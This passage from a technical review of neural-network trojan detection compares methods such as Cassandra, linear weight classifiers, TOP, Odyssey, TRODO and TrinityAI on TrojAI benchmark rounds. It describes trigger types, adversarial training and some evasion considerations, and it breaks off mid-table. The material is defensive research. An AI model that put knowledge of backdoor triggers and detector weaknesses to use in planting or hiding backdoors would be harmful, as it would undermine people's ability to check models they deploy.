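Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on TrojAI's round 0, a set of 200 traffic-sign networks made the same way as those of round 1. The table shows the share of networks that each version classified correctly.

| Perturbations used | Without attack difficulty | With attack difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One L∞ perturbation from all the images | 77.5% | 82.5% |
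| Ten L∞ perturbations | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Ten L∞ and ten L2 perturbations | 85.0% | 92.5% |

Using ten batches added 7.5 points, and attack difficulty added between 5 and 7.5. The evidence for the L2 stream is weaker, because it added nothing without attack difficulty and 2.5 points with it, or five networks out of 200. At this sample size, an accuracy of 92.5% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The total gain of 15 points is too large to be due to chance.

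On round 1, with 1,000 networks, the full detector's accuracy was 92.0%. These figures come from cross-validation, with the team training on four fifths of the networks and testing on the rest. Independent support comes from NIST's hidden test for round 0, where Cassandra had the best AUC (0.98) and cross-entropy (0.16) in a June 2020 snapshot of the leaderboard. Its precision and recall there correspond to finding 96 of 100 trojaned networks with one false alarm.

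A classifier trained on known triggers may fail on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with small digit-recognition networks, using two trigger patterns, 240 networks for training and 60 for testing. A classifier trained on only the first pattern scored 93.3% on networks with that pattern and 90.0% on networks with the second. One trained on only the second scored 91.7% on both. Changing the trigger therefore made little difference, at most two networks out of 60. But both patterns were local marks on the same digits, and the networks had the same three designs.

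A change of network design reduced accuracy more. When Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on some designs and tested it on others, accuracy was 13% lower on round 0 and 6.4% lower on round 1 than when they trained it on a mixture of all the designs. On Odysseus, a collection of over 3,000 small image classifiers, it was 9.0% to 14.7% lower. A tester whose reference networks don't include the suspect network's design should expect a similar loss, even if the task is the same.

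### Naming the target class

Cassandra can also predict which class the attacker chose. Once the classifier has labeled a network as trojaned, the tester computes, for each class, a targeted perturbation and its attack difficulty. A class with an anomaly index above 2 under the median-based outlier rule is the predicted target. For this step, Cassandra saves time by using the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount according to the sign of its gradient.

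On round 1 this procedure was right for 88.1% of networks. Applying the outlier rule to every network without the classifier's output gave 70.0%. Replacing that output with the true clean and trojaned labels gave 91.7%, so most of the procedure's errors on this round came from the outlier rule. The corresponding figures for round 0 were 94.7%, 72.5% and 98.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack difficulty identified the target class when the L1 norm alone, the measure Neural Cleanse uses, did not. This is limited evidence against Neural Cleanse, because a single fast-gradient step moves every pixel by the same amount and so has nearly the same L1 norm for every class. Only the success rate can distinguish the classes in that case. Neural Cleanse minimises the norms it compares, which makes them more informative.

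The two versions of the paper define the success rate in this step differently. The preprint counts the images that the perturbation sends to the target class, while the formula in the journal version counts the images of a class that change to any other class. Only the preprint's definition directly measures how easy it is to reach a suspected target.

### What changed in the journal version

The journal version drops the 50-by-50 window. The detector now uses only two features, MobileNetV3's description of the perturbation's spatial pattern and the difficulty of the attack. It now uses separately trained networks for the L∞ and L2 perturbations and averages their probabilities. The journal version keeps the idea that the trigger leaves a local trace, but no part of the detector is designed specifically to find it.

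Zhang and colleagues also added a data-free variant. It starts from random noise and searches for a perturbation that strongly excites every layer of the network, by minimising

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar f_i(v)$$

where $\bar f_i(v)$ is the mean activation of layer $i$ when the input is the perturbation itself. No clean images guide the search, which relies on the excess activity to disturb the features that the network normally uses. In the team's comparisons with earlier detectors, the standard version was the most accurate on five of six sets of networks, and the data-free version beat the earlier detectors on four. The data-free version still needs reference networks to train its classifier. The standard version used 500 clean images per network, more than most networks in rounds 2 and 3 came with.

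All six sets used local triggers. The tests did not include the filters of round 2 or the adversarial training of round 3. Adversarial training is a particular worry because it makes networks harder to attack, and a classifier that has learned to associate high attack difficulty with clean networks could label an adversarially trained trojaned network as clean.

### Classifying the weights directly

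Training changes a network's weights, and everything Cassandra measures follows from them, so a classifier might work on the weights alone, without perturbations or images. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights distinguished trojaned networks from clean ones no better than guessing on a set of image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11. This was unexpected, because a trojaned network must react strongly to a small trigger and so might be thought to have larger weights. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did hold some information about the backdoor.

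Their own detector is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the suspect's weights and converts it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot\theta+b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of the network's weights, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the reference networks. The detector gives each weight one fixed coefficient, does not account for interactions between weights, and never runs the suspect network.

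Such a sum makes sense only if the same position in the list means the same thing in every network. Huster and colleagues made the weights comparable in several steps:

1. They trained a separate classifier for each network design and left out any layers whose size varied between networks, such as a last layer with a different number of classes.
2. They ranked the weight tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up each layer) by how well each one alone identified trojaned networks in held-out data, and kept the best 25. Without this step, a block of 20 million weights could drown out a more informative block of 64.
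3. They measured how well each remaining weight ranked trojaned networks above clean ones, and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUC was furthest from 0.5.
4. They subtracted the weights of the shared starting network, if there was one, and divided each tensor by its standard deviation.

Picking the best weights out of millions makes false discoveries likely. Suppose a tester has 50 clean and 50 trojaned reference networks, and compares them on 20 million independent weights, none of which is related to backdoors. By chance alone, the best 1,000 weights would still have AUCs above about 0.73 or below about 0.27. Selected weights can therefore look informative on the reference networks but be useless on a new one, so a detector can only be judged on networks that weren't used to select its weights.

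Subtracting a starting network's weights helps because many networks begin as copies of the same public model, which the seller then fine-tunes. If a weight started at 0.410 and is now 0.412, the difference of 0.002 shows the effect of fine-tuning, which is hard to see from the final value alone. Subtraction becomes useful to a linear rule when combined with scaling, since subtraction alone moves all the networks by the same amount and doesn't make two groups easier to separate. Dividing by the standard deviation after subtracting scales the changes instead of the original weights, which puts networks that changed a lot and networks that barely changed on the same scale.

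### The order of the neurons

Weights are harder to compare when each network is trained from different random weights, because the weight at a given position has unrelated roles in different networks. The neurons in a hidden layer can swap places, together with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer with ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and training is as likely to produce one as another.

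Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the numbers in each tensor. If one network has the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8 in a layer and another has 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, sorting turns both lists into −0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The classifier can no longer use the weight of a particular connection, but it can use the largest weight in a layer or the hundredth largest.

On the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose networks all started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. On fine-tuned networks, sorting can discard useful information, because the neurons mostly keep the positions they had in the starting network. The table compares the two versions with the best competing detector in each of TrojAI's later rounds.

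| Round | Task | Unsorted AUC | Sorted AUC | Best competitor's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Huster and colleagues ran the same method on all six rounds, while the competitors had generally tailored their detectors to one, so the method's results are impressive except on round 13. However, detectors with a good AUC did not always give usable probabilities. On round 16, the unsorted detector's cross-entropy was 0.69, about the same as always predicting a probability of 0.5.

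Reese and colleagues describe detectors that handle reordered neurons without sorting them. These detectors summarise each layer with numbers that don't depend on the order, such as its largest weight, its spread and its singular values (which measure how strongly the layer can stretch its input). One of these pipelines, which feeds the summaries to a standard classifier, had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on five of the seven rounds from 12 to 18. Its AUC was 0.75 on round 13 and 0.72 on round 18, a malware-detection task. The linear detector's AUC on round 13 was only 0.52, which suggests that coarse summaries carry over to new networks better than individual weights do.

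Another TrojAI team built a neural network that detects trojans from a network's raw weights and gives the same output regardless of how the neurons are ordered. Its AUC was 0.80 on networks that detect malicious PDF files, compared with 0.67 for a similar detector given histograms of the weights. Memory limited its wider use, because a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes could not handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

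### What a linear rule's success means

For a linear rule to work on new networks, poisoning must shift roughly the same weights in the same direction across networks. This is plausible in a benchmark, where one organisation trains all the networks with the same software and often from the same starting weights, but much less plausible for a network from an unknown seller, who may have used different data and settings. An AUC of 0.99 on round 11 shows that clean and trojaned networks from one production process differ consistently, but doesn't establish that the detector has found a general property of backdoors.

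In Round 13, the linear detector did little better than guessing when the test networks had different distributions and triggers from the training networks. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which examines the suspect network's behaviour and so depends less on its resemblance to the training networks.

There is also evidence that the detector can recognize trojaned networks whose trigger was absent from its training data. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks to classify pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. A sorted detector whose trojaned training examples all used checkerboards had AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on watermarks, depending on the network design. When trained on watermarks and tested on checkerboards, it had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.83. The two triggers evidently affected the weights in similar ways.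 This was an easier test than round 13, though, because the clothing data and network designs stayed the same.

The reinforcement-learning networks in rounds 14 and 16 started from random weights, which should have made sorting essential, yet the unsorted detector did as well as the sorted one or slightly better. Some informative weights must have kept the same positions across networks. Huster and colleagues' account of when sorting matters is therefore incomplete, and a tester should try both versions on held-out reference networks.

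The size of the suspect network also affects detection. A network with far more weights than its task requires has more room to store a backdoor without disturbing the rest of the network. In round 9, a set of language networks, the linear detector did better on question-answering networks with the simpler designs than on those with the most complex one. Reese and colleagues likewise found that weight-based detection became less accurate as networks grew, with the data and trigger type held fixed. A shortage of reference networks could explain part of this, because a classifier with more weights to choose from needs more examples to avoid picking misleading ones.

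### The cost of reference networks

Cassandra trained on 160 networks at a time for round 0 and 800 for round 1. The linear detector generally needs about 50 networks of each design, so a collection that mixes designs has to be large. Round 9's 210 training networks covered nine combinations of task and design, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the networks from the published test set, which was three times as large, the average AUC rose to 0.77. The easiest cases need fewer networks. With sorting, 20 of the clothing networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95.

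The reference networks also have to resemble the suspect network. NIST ran the detectors submitted for rounds 2, 3 and 4 on networks from all three, and Reese and colleagues report that many did well only on their own round. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on round 2, although the two rounds differed mainly in adversarial training. Another team's later detectors generalized better. Its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3, so exposure to more kinds of network seems to have helped. The submitted detectors used various methods, so the problem isn't limited to classifiers of weights or perturbations. Query-only detectors such as MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns also train on reference networks.

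A buyer with no reference set has to make one, which means training dozens or hundreds of networks and poisoning about half of them. The buyer has to guess at the triggers, although the transfer experiments suggest that the guess doesn't have to be exact. Matching the design and training process of the seller's network matters more. This is easiest if the seller fine-tuned a well-known public network, because the buyer can fine-tune copies of it and subtract its original weights. The buyer still needs enough data to train networks on the task, which takes more than a few clean samples per class. A buyer may be able to afford this for a small image classifier, but usually not for a very large network.

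Once the classifier exists, checking another similar network takes little effort. But the classifier gives only a probability, not a trigger that a person could inspect or try out. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen a large number of networks and trigger inversion to examine the suspicious ones. This can save a lot of computation, but any trojaned network that the screening misses never reaches trigger inversion.

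Some weight tests avoid reference networks by comparing the classes of one network, as Neural Cleanse does. A team at the University of California, San Diego, summed the weights in each class's row of the last layer. In most designs, the activations entering this layer are never negative. If a trigger works on every source class, the target class must get the highest score whatever else is in the image, so its row tends to develop large positive weights. The team compared the sums using Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose the sums for five classes are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 4.6. The gap is 2.3 and the range is 2.8, so $Q$ is 0.82. This exceeds 0.71, the usual 95% threshold for five values, so the test flags the last class.

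This effect is less expected when a trigger works on only one source class, because the network then has to map a much narrower range of features to the target class. The natural variation between rows also depends on the network's design and data, and reference networks can improve the San Diego team's threshold. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses a wider set of indicators from the last layer, including the norm of each class's weights and its bias, the constant added to its score. An unusually high bias is suspicious because an attacker can raise it directly to favour the target class. But a clean network trained on unbalanced data can also favour one class, so the tester still needs to know roughly what is normal for similar networks.

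## Testing whether perturbations carry over to other images

A detector needs fewer reference networks if it measures one property that is already expected to be stronger in trojaned networks, because the tester then uses them only to set the cut-off. TOP (transferability of perturbation) is a detector of this kind. Huster and Ekwedike based it on their finding that an adversarial perturbation computed for one image is more likely to change the prediction on other images if the network is trojaned. The tester computes a perturbation for each clean image, adds it to every image in turn, and counts the predictions that change.

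### Fool rate and fool concentration

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the clean images, $\delta_j$ the perturbation computed for $x_j$, and $\hat c(x)$ the class that the network predicts for $x$. The fool rate is the share of all $n^2$ pairs of image and perturbation in which the prediction changes:

$$\text{FR}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,j)\text{ with }\hat c(x_i+\delta_j)\neq \hat c(x_i)}{n^2}$$

The fool concentration counts only the changes to a single class, whichever class receives the most:

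$$\text{FC}=\max_{k}\;\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,j)\text{ with }\hat c(x_i+\delta_j)=k\text{ and }\hat c(x_i)\neq k}{n^2}$$

The perturbations are untargeted, so each search pushes an image away from its predicted class without aiming for a particular new class. The number of searches therefore depends on the number of images, not the number of classes.

Suppose a network recognises four kinds of road sign, and the tester has one image of each of three kinds. The table shows what the network predicts for each image after the tester adds each perturbation.

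| | Perturbation from the stop sign | Perturbation from the yield sign | Perturbation from the no-entry sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | speed limit | speed limit | stop |
| Yield sign | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
| No-entry sign | stop | no entry | speed limit |

Seven of the nine predictions change, so the fool rate is 7/9, or 0.78. Six of the seven change to "speed limit", so the fool concentration is 6/9, or 0.67. If the seven changes had been spread as evenly as possible over the four classes, the fool rate would still be 0.78 but the fool concentration would be only 0.22.

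Both formulas include the pairs on the table's diagonal, where a perturbation is applied to the image it came from, so success there isn't evidence of transfer. These pairs can add as much as $1/n$ to either count, which is a third in this example but only 0.01 with 100 images. With very few images, it is better to leave these pairs out.

Fool concentration separated trojaned from clean TrojAI networks better than fool rate did, and Huster and Ekwedike used it for their main results. This makes sense for a backdoor with one target class. A clean network can be fragile enough for many perturbations to carry over, but it has no backdoor that would send most of the images to the same class.

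A backdoor with one source class should be harder to detect this way. Suppose a network has five classes and the tester has the same number of images from each. Even if every perturbation computed from a source-class image reproduces the trigger, it will reliably work only on other images of that class. Pairs in which both images come from the source class make up 4% of the total, or 0.16% if there are 25 classes. More pairs would count if the trigger also worked on some images from other classes, but Huster and Ekwedike don't break down their results by number of source classes, so it's unclear how much having only one matters in practice.

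*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) defines expected transferability, a related quantity that avoids this dilution. It is the probability that a near-minimal perturbation for one random image of a class also changes the prediction on another random image of the same class. The paper defines it for two-class networks, where there are too few values to apply an outlier rule.

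### Why a trigger carries over

A trigger that makes the same change to every image, such as a checkerboard in one corner or a faint watermark, acts as a built-in universal perturbation. If the search on one image finds a perturbation close to the trigger, that perturbation should work on other images too.

Huster and Ekwedike extend this argument to any trigger that a linear rule can detect. Suppose some weights $W$ and a constant $b$ make $W\cdot x+b$ almost always negative on clean images and positive on triggered ones. A network can easily learn this rule during training. Moving any image in the direction $W$ then raises the sum and pushes the image towards the target class.

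They also tested two triggers designed to defeat linear rules. The first reflects three pixels around their average values, so a pixel with an average of 0.5 changes from 0.3 to 0.7. The second changes one pixel according to its rank within the image's class. A value at the 90th percentile becomes the value at the 10th, and vice versa, so the pixel's distribution in each class stays the same.

To check that the triggers worked, they trained logistic regressions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The checkerboard and watermark left accuracy on clean images at 84%, and both triggers worked every time. The three-pixel trigger reduced clean accuracy to 67% and worked 66% of the time. The one-pixel trigger reduced it to 77% and worked 20% of the time.

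Neural networks learned the two non-linear triggers much better than the other two, with success rates of 87% to 93% for three pixels and 70% to 73% for one pixel. For each of the four triggers, perturbations carried over to other images more readily in trojaned networks than in clean ones. The table gives the results for a convolutional network and a fully connected one.

| Trigger | Convolutional: fool rate | Convolutional: fool concentration | Fully connected: fool rate | Fully connected: fool concentration |
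|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Checkerboard | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three pixels | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| One pixel | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The clean networks had a fool rate of 0.08, and the trojaned networks had rates from 0.30 to 0.81. Huster and Ekwedike call the result for the non-linear triggers surprising but don't explain it. One plausible explanation is that a network can detect a flipped pixel only by comparing it with the rest of the image, which makes the prediction depend heavily on that pixel. The direction of the flip varies, but many images have a similar value at that pixel, so a change that works on an image where the pixel is dark should work on others where it is dark. The search also suited these triggers because it concentrated its changes on about 1% of the pixels (eight of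 784) at each step.

The full Fashion-MNIST test used 40 networks of varied designs, half of them trojaned, and fool concentration detected the trojaned ones with an AUC of 0.96. Huster and Ekwedike then calibrated the probabilities on one kind of trigger and tested them on another. The cross-entropy ranged from 0.03 to 0.43 depending on the pair of triggers, so the cut-off carried over reasonably well.

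### Choosing what to search for

TOP doesn't need an accurate copy of the trigger, but Huster and Ekwedike found that a closer copy usually makes it easier to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. The permitted changes should therefore include something like the trigger and as little else as possible. For a patch, Huster and Ekwedike limit the total change and concentrate it on a few pixels. A limit on the change to each pixel or on the Euclidean norm suits a watermark better.

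Neither kind of limit suits a filter trigger, whose changes are both widespread and large. Huster and Ekwedike's answer is the adversarial filter. The tester searches for the numbers in a small convolutional filter $w$ instead of a change to each pixel:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,f(x+w*x)\big)$$

The convolution $w*x$ computes a weighted sum of nearby values at every position in the image, using the same weights each time. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels and mixes three colour channels has only 81 numbers, far fewer than the image has pixel values. It can change the whole picture, but only by applying the same rule everywhere. The paper doesn't specify whether the tester reuses the filter $w$ or the pixel changes that $w$ made to the first image. Applying the same filter to each new image seems more natural, since that's how the attacker's filter works.

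A perturbation that is too weak fools neither clean nor trojaned networks, and one that is too strong fools both. The useful range depends on the network's design and on whether it had adversarial training. Huster and Ekwedike therefore repeat the test at strengths spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, from nearly harmless to overwhelming, and feed all the scores into a logistic regression.

With many scores and few reference networks, the regression can pick up accidental patterns and wrongly treat a high fool concentration as a sign of a clean network. To prevent this, Huster and Ekwedike fit the regression, remove every score with a negative weight, and repeat until all the weights are positive. They report that this consistently improved results, especially with small training sets. A possible drawback is that a regression with only positive weights can't subtract a network's general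 fragility at one strength from its score at another.

### TOP on the TrojAI networks

For the main TrojAI results, Huster and Ekwedike calibrated the detector on a random quarter of each round's training networks.

| Networks | Cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, polygons | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Round 2, polygons | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Round 2, filters | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Round 2, both | 0.49 | 0.85 |
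| Round 3, polygons | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Round 3, filters | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Round 3, both | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Adversarial training in round 3 didn't hurt polygon detection, but the AUC for filters fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Only the round 3 polygon result came close to the programme's cross-entropy goal of 0.3465.

The results for single trigger types may be too optimistic for a tester who doesn't know the trigger. In round 2, the AUC for both triggers together is lower than the AUC for either polygons or filters alone. This couldn't happen if one detector had scored all the networks against the same clean ones, because the combined AUC would then be a weighted average of the other two. Huster and Ekwedike therefore probably calibrated a separate detector for each trigger type, and the rows for both types are the fairer guide.

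The test still worked, but less accurately, when the search didn't match the trigger type. Adversarial filters detected polygon triggers with an AUC above 0.7 in rounds 2 and 3. Sparse pixel changes were less effective on filter triggers, though still better than guessing. Knowing the trigger type helped in a small test on ten CIFAR-10 networks, half of them trojaned with a filter. The AUC was 0.92 with adversarial filters alone and fell to 0.84 when the pixel searches were added. These figures are rough because each trial used eight networks for calibration and only two for testing.

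TOP's main advantage is that it can work with very few reference networks. With one clean and one trojaned network for calibration, its AUC averaged over 200 random draws was above 0.8 in all three rounds. It needed more networks to give good probabilities. Reducing the cross-entropy to 0.5 took between 4 and 32, depending on the round. But according to their labels, the graphs cover only clean networks and networks with polygon triggers. The paper doesn't show how many networks TOP needs when the trigger could also be a filter.

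Huster and Ekwedike also calibrated the detector on each round and tested it on all three. When the calibration and test rounds differed, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.88. The two lowest values, 0.68 and 0.70, came from pairing round 1 with round 3, which differ the most. Calibrating on round 2 and testing on round 3, or the reverse, changed the AUC by at most 0.03 compared with using the same round for both.

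The same-round AUCs in this experiment were 0.87, 0.78 and 0.76, while the main results for the same rounds were 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It describes the cross-round results as covering "all models" in the benchmark, so the test networks may have been different, and the detector may also have used fewer kinds of search. Comparing a cross-round AUC with the main results will overestimate how much changing rounds lowers the AUC, because part of the gap also appears in this experiment's same-round results.

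### Moving all the images in one direction

TOP applies each image's perturbation to other images separately. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) first combine the perturbation directions from many images, then test the combined direction on the remaining images. They expected a trojaned network to have a dominant direction along which most images are close to a decision boundary, whereas images in a clean network should need different directions.

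To look for this, they used DeepFool to find the shortest path from each image to a boundary, scaled all the paths to the same length, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the paths share directions. If all the paths were parallel, only one value would be above zero. On CIFAR-10 networks, the first few values were similar for clean and trojaned networks, but the later ones fell faster for trojaned networks, which suggests that their paths are better aligned.

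The evidence is less clear for the most common kind of backdoor, in which all classes share one target. The first 100 singular values accounted for 3% more of the total than in clean networks when each source class had its own target, as expected, but 2% less when all classes shared one. Edraki and colleagues take the decrease to mean that a single target makes the boundary slightly more curved, but it also weakens the case for a dominant direction in single-target networks.

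The distance to the boundary also gave mixed results. Trojaned networks with a single target had a shorter distance on average than clean networks on all four sets measured, including 3.44 against 5.73 on TrojAI's round 0. This supports Cassandra's hypothesis that trojaned networks are easier to fool. But when each class had a separate target, the distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.97, slightly longer than the 0.92 for clean networks.

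The detector builds one perturbation $r$ from a batch of images:

1. Starting from $r=0$, it adds $r$ to each image and computes the step $t_i$ that would take the image to the nearest boundary.
2. It scales every step to length 1 and adds them all to $r$.
3. It rescales $r$ to a fixed length $\xi$.
4. It repeats the process until the network gets half of the batch wrong, or ten rounds have passed.

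The tester then adds $r$ to the remaining clean images and calls the network trojaned if its error rate on them is at least 50%. Scaling the steps to the same length gives each image equal weight in the direction of $r$. If the steps for four images all point the same way, $r$ moves each image by the full $\xi$ along its own step. If the four steps are at right angles to each other, $r$ moves each image by only half of $\xi$ along its own step, and with 100 such images, by a tenth.

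Edraki and colleagues built the Odysseus collection and tested the detector on it and on TrojAI. The detector was 98.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 networks, and it detected over 96% of the trojaned ones for every arrangement of source and target classes. Accuracy was lower on handwritten digits (86.4%) and clothing (85.3%). The detector wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean digit networks, whereas on clothing it had no false alarms but missed over a quarter of the trojaned networks. On TrojAI, accuracy fell from 85.0% in round 0 to 83.4% in round 1, 73.0% in round 2 and 61.1% in round 3.

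The detector still needs the right perturbation length, even though its 50% cut-off seems to remove the need for reference networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.7% with $\xi=10$, 76.1% with $\xi=7.5$ and 69.4% with $\xi=12.5$. Accuracy also fell to 60.9% when the search stopped at an error rate of 40% instead of 50%. Edraki and colleagues say that the detector isn't overly sensitive to its settings. That is true of the final cut-off, since accuracy stayed above 95% for values between 40% and 60%, but clearly not of the perturbation length or the stopping point. TOP uses a range of strengths, so it doesn't have to pick one value, but it needs a few networks for calibration.

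The detector worked well on unfamiliar triggers when the networks were otherwise familiar, reaching 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks trojaned with colour filters. Round 3 was much harder. Edraki and colleagues attribute this to the effect of adversarial training on the shape of the boundary and to the shortage of clean images, which left only five per class for finding the direction. Round 2 had the same shortage, so adversarial training probably accounts for much of the further drop from 73.0% in Round 2 to 61.1% in Round 3.

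### Starting from images the network shouldn't recognise

Adversarial training makes a network resist small changes to images like the ones it trained on, but usually protects it much less on other images. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduces TRODO, which uses this gap by perturbing out-of-distribution images, which don't resemble the training data.

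A classifier should be unsure about an image that belongs to none of its classes, so its highest class probability should be low. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a trojaned network has blind spots, regions where such an image gets a confident prediction because the network has overfitted to the trigger. They first checked this by adding real triggers to images of random noise, which made trojaned networks much more confident. Since a tester doesn't have the trigger, TRODO uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the network's confidence, and measures the average rise:

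$$S=\operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[\max_c f_c(x+\delta)-\max_c f_c(x)\big]$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. A large rise suggests a backdoor. TOP and Odyssey carry perturbations from one image to another, whereas TRODO computes a new one for each image and measures only how large a rise a limited change can produce.

The images should differ moderately from the training data, so that they start nearer the decision boundaries. If the tester has some clean samples, TRODO makes suitable images by warping, rotating, and cutting and pasting parts of them. If not, a version called TRODO-Zero does the same to Tiny ImageNet, a public set of everyday photographs. The choice of images has a large effect on detection accuracy, which for CIFAR-10 networks was 96.8% with the similar photographs of the STL-10 set but only 78.7% with pictures of clothing.

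TRODO also needs a clean network of the same design as the suspect, which the tester can train on a public dataset. Mirzaei and colleagues choose the size limit for the perturbations so that this network's average confidence reaches 0.5. To set the cut-off, they fit a normal distribution to the network's scores on 50 images and choose the value that all 50 would stay below with 95% probability, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The suspect network might come from a quite different training process, and a single clean network can't show how much scores vary between processes.

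With the published cut-offs, TRODO's pseudocode will pass every ResNet-18 network as clean. It compares $S$ directly with cut-offs that, for ResNet-18, a common network design, are between 1.13 and 1.16, but $S$ is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. The cut-offs only make sense if the tester first converts $S$ to $-\ln(1-S)$, which appears in the paper's main text. A cut-off of 1.15 then corresponds to an average rise of 0.68. A network with two or three classes could never reach this, because its highest probability is already at least a half or a third before the rise.

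Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets with eight kinds of attack, using 160 clean and 160 trojaned networks in each set. The table compares TRODO's average accuracy on ResNet-18 networks with that of the best of nine earlier detectors.

| Backdoor and training | TRODO | TRODO-Zero | Best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, standard training | 90.7% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
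| One target, adversarial training | 87.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| A target for each class, standard training | 87.5% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| A target for each class, adversarial training | 86.1% | 78.8% | 57.7% |

TRODO lost at most 3.4 points on adversarially trained networks, which supports the reasoning behind the method. The comparison with earlier detectors is harder to trust. For example, Neural Cleanse is listed at 23.1% accuracy on standard networks with a target for each class. Half of the networks were clean, so a detector that called every network clean would have scored 50%. To score 23.1%, Neural Cleanse would have had to flag more than half of the clean networks, and the paper doesn't explain why it would.

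On TrojAI, TRODO's accuracy was 85.7% in round 1, 78.1% in round 2 and 77.2% in round 3. The small drop in round 3 is again encouraging, given how badly Odyssey's detector did there. K-Arm was more accurate than TRODO in rounds 0, 1 and 3, although Mirzaei and colleagues say that TRODO's advantage over other methods extends to TrojAI. TRODO was faster, taking 122 seconds per network in round 3 compared with 1,634 for K-Arm. TRODO's accuracy fell to 61.3% in round 11, a later set of image classifiers.

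Mirzaei and colleagues also prove, for linear networks and an approximation of two-layer ones, that sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger. In their experiments on much deeper networks, however, TRODO's average accuracy was only slightly lower with 1% of the data poisoned (88.8%) than with 10% (90.7%), so poisoning fewer images does little to help an attacker evade this test.

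## Finding trigger neurons with counterfactual attributions

Most of the detectors described so far change a network's input and observe how its predictions change. A tester with white-box access can also change the activations inside the network. Sikka and colleagues at the research institute SRI International did this in a detector called TrinityAI. They expected a few neurons in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, to encode the trigger. They called these ghost neurons because the neurons point to a trigger that isn't in the image. An adversarial search can find a weakness other than the planted one. Looking for the trigger's neurons directly should avoid that, but the tester has to recognise them from clean images alone.

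### From attributions to accuracy curves

TrinityAI treats each class in turn as the possible target. For a candidate class $k$, it gives neuron $i$ the score

$$\alpha_i^{k}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}A_i^{k}(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images from other classes and $A_i^{k}(x)$ is the neuron's attribution towards $k$ on image $x$. These attributions are counterfactual, since the network doesn't predict $k$ on any of the images. The tester then builds a curve for the class:

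1. Rank the neurons from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Set the top neuron to twice the largest activation in the layer, leave the other neurons alone, and measure the network's accuracy on clean images.
3. Set the next neuron in the ranking to the same level as well, measure the accuracy again, and continue down the list.

If $k$ is the attacker's target and the top few neurons encode the trigger, exciting them should work like putting the trigger on every image, and accuracy should drop sharply. For a class with no backdoor, the evidence should be spread over many neurons, so accuracy should fall more gradually. Producing the curves takes little computation because changing the penultimate layer affects only the last step of the calculation, so the tester runs each image through the rest of the network once.

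The table shows a layer of four neurons on one clean image, with the weights towards the true class and a candidate class. In the trojaned network, the candidate is the attacker's target.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to true class | Weight to candidate, trojaned | Attribution, trojaned | Weight to candidate, clean | Attribution, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
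| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

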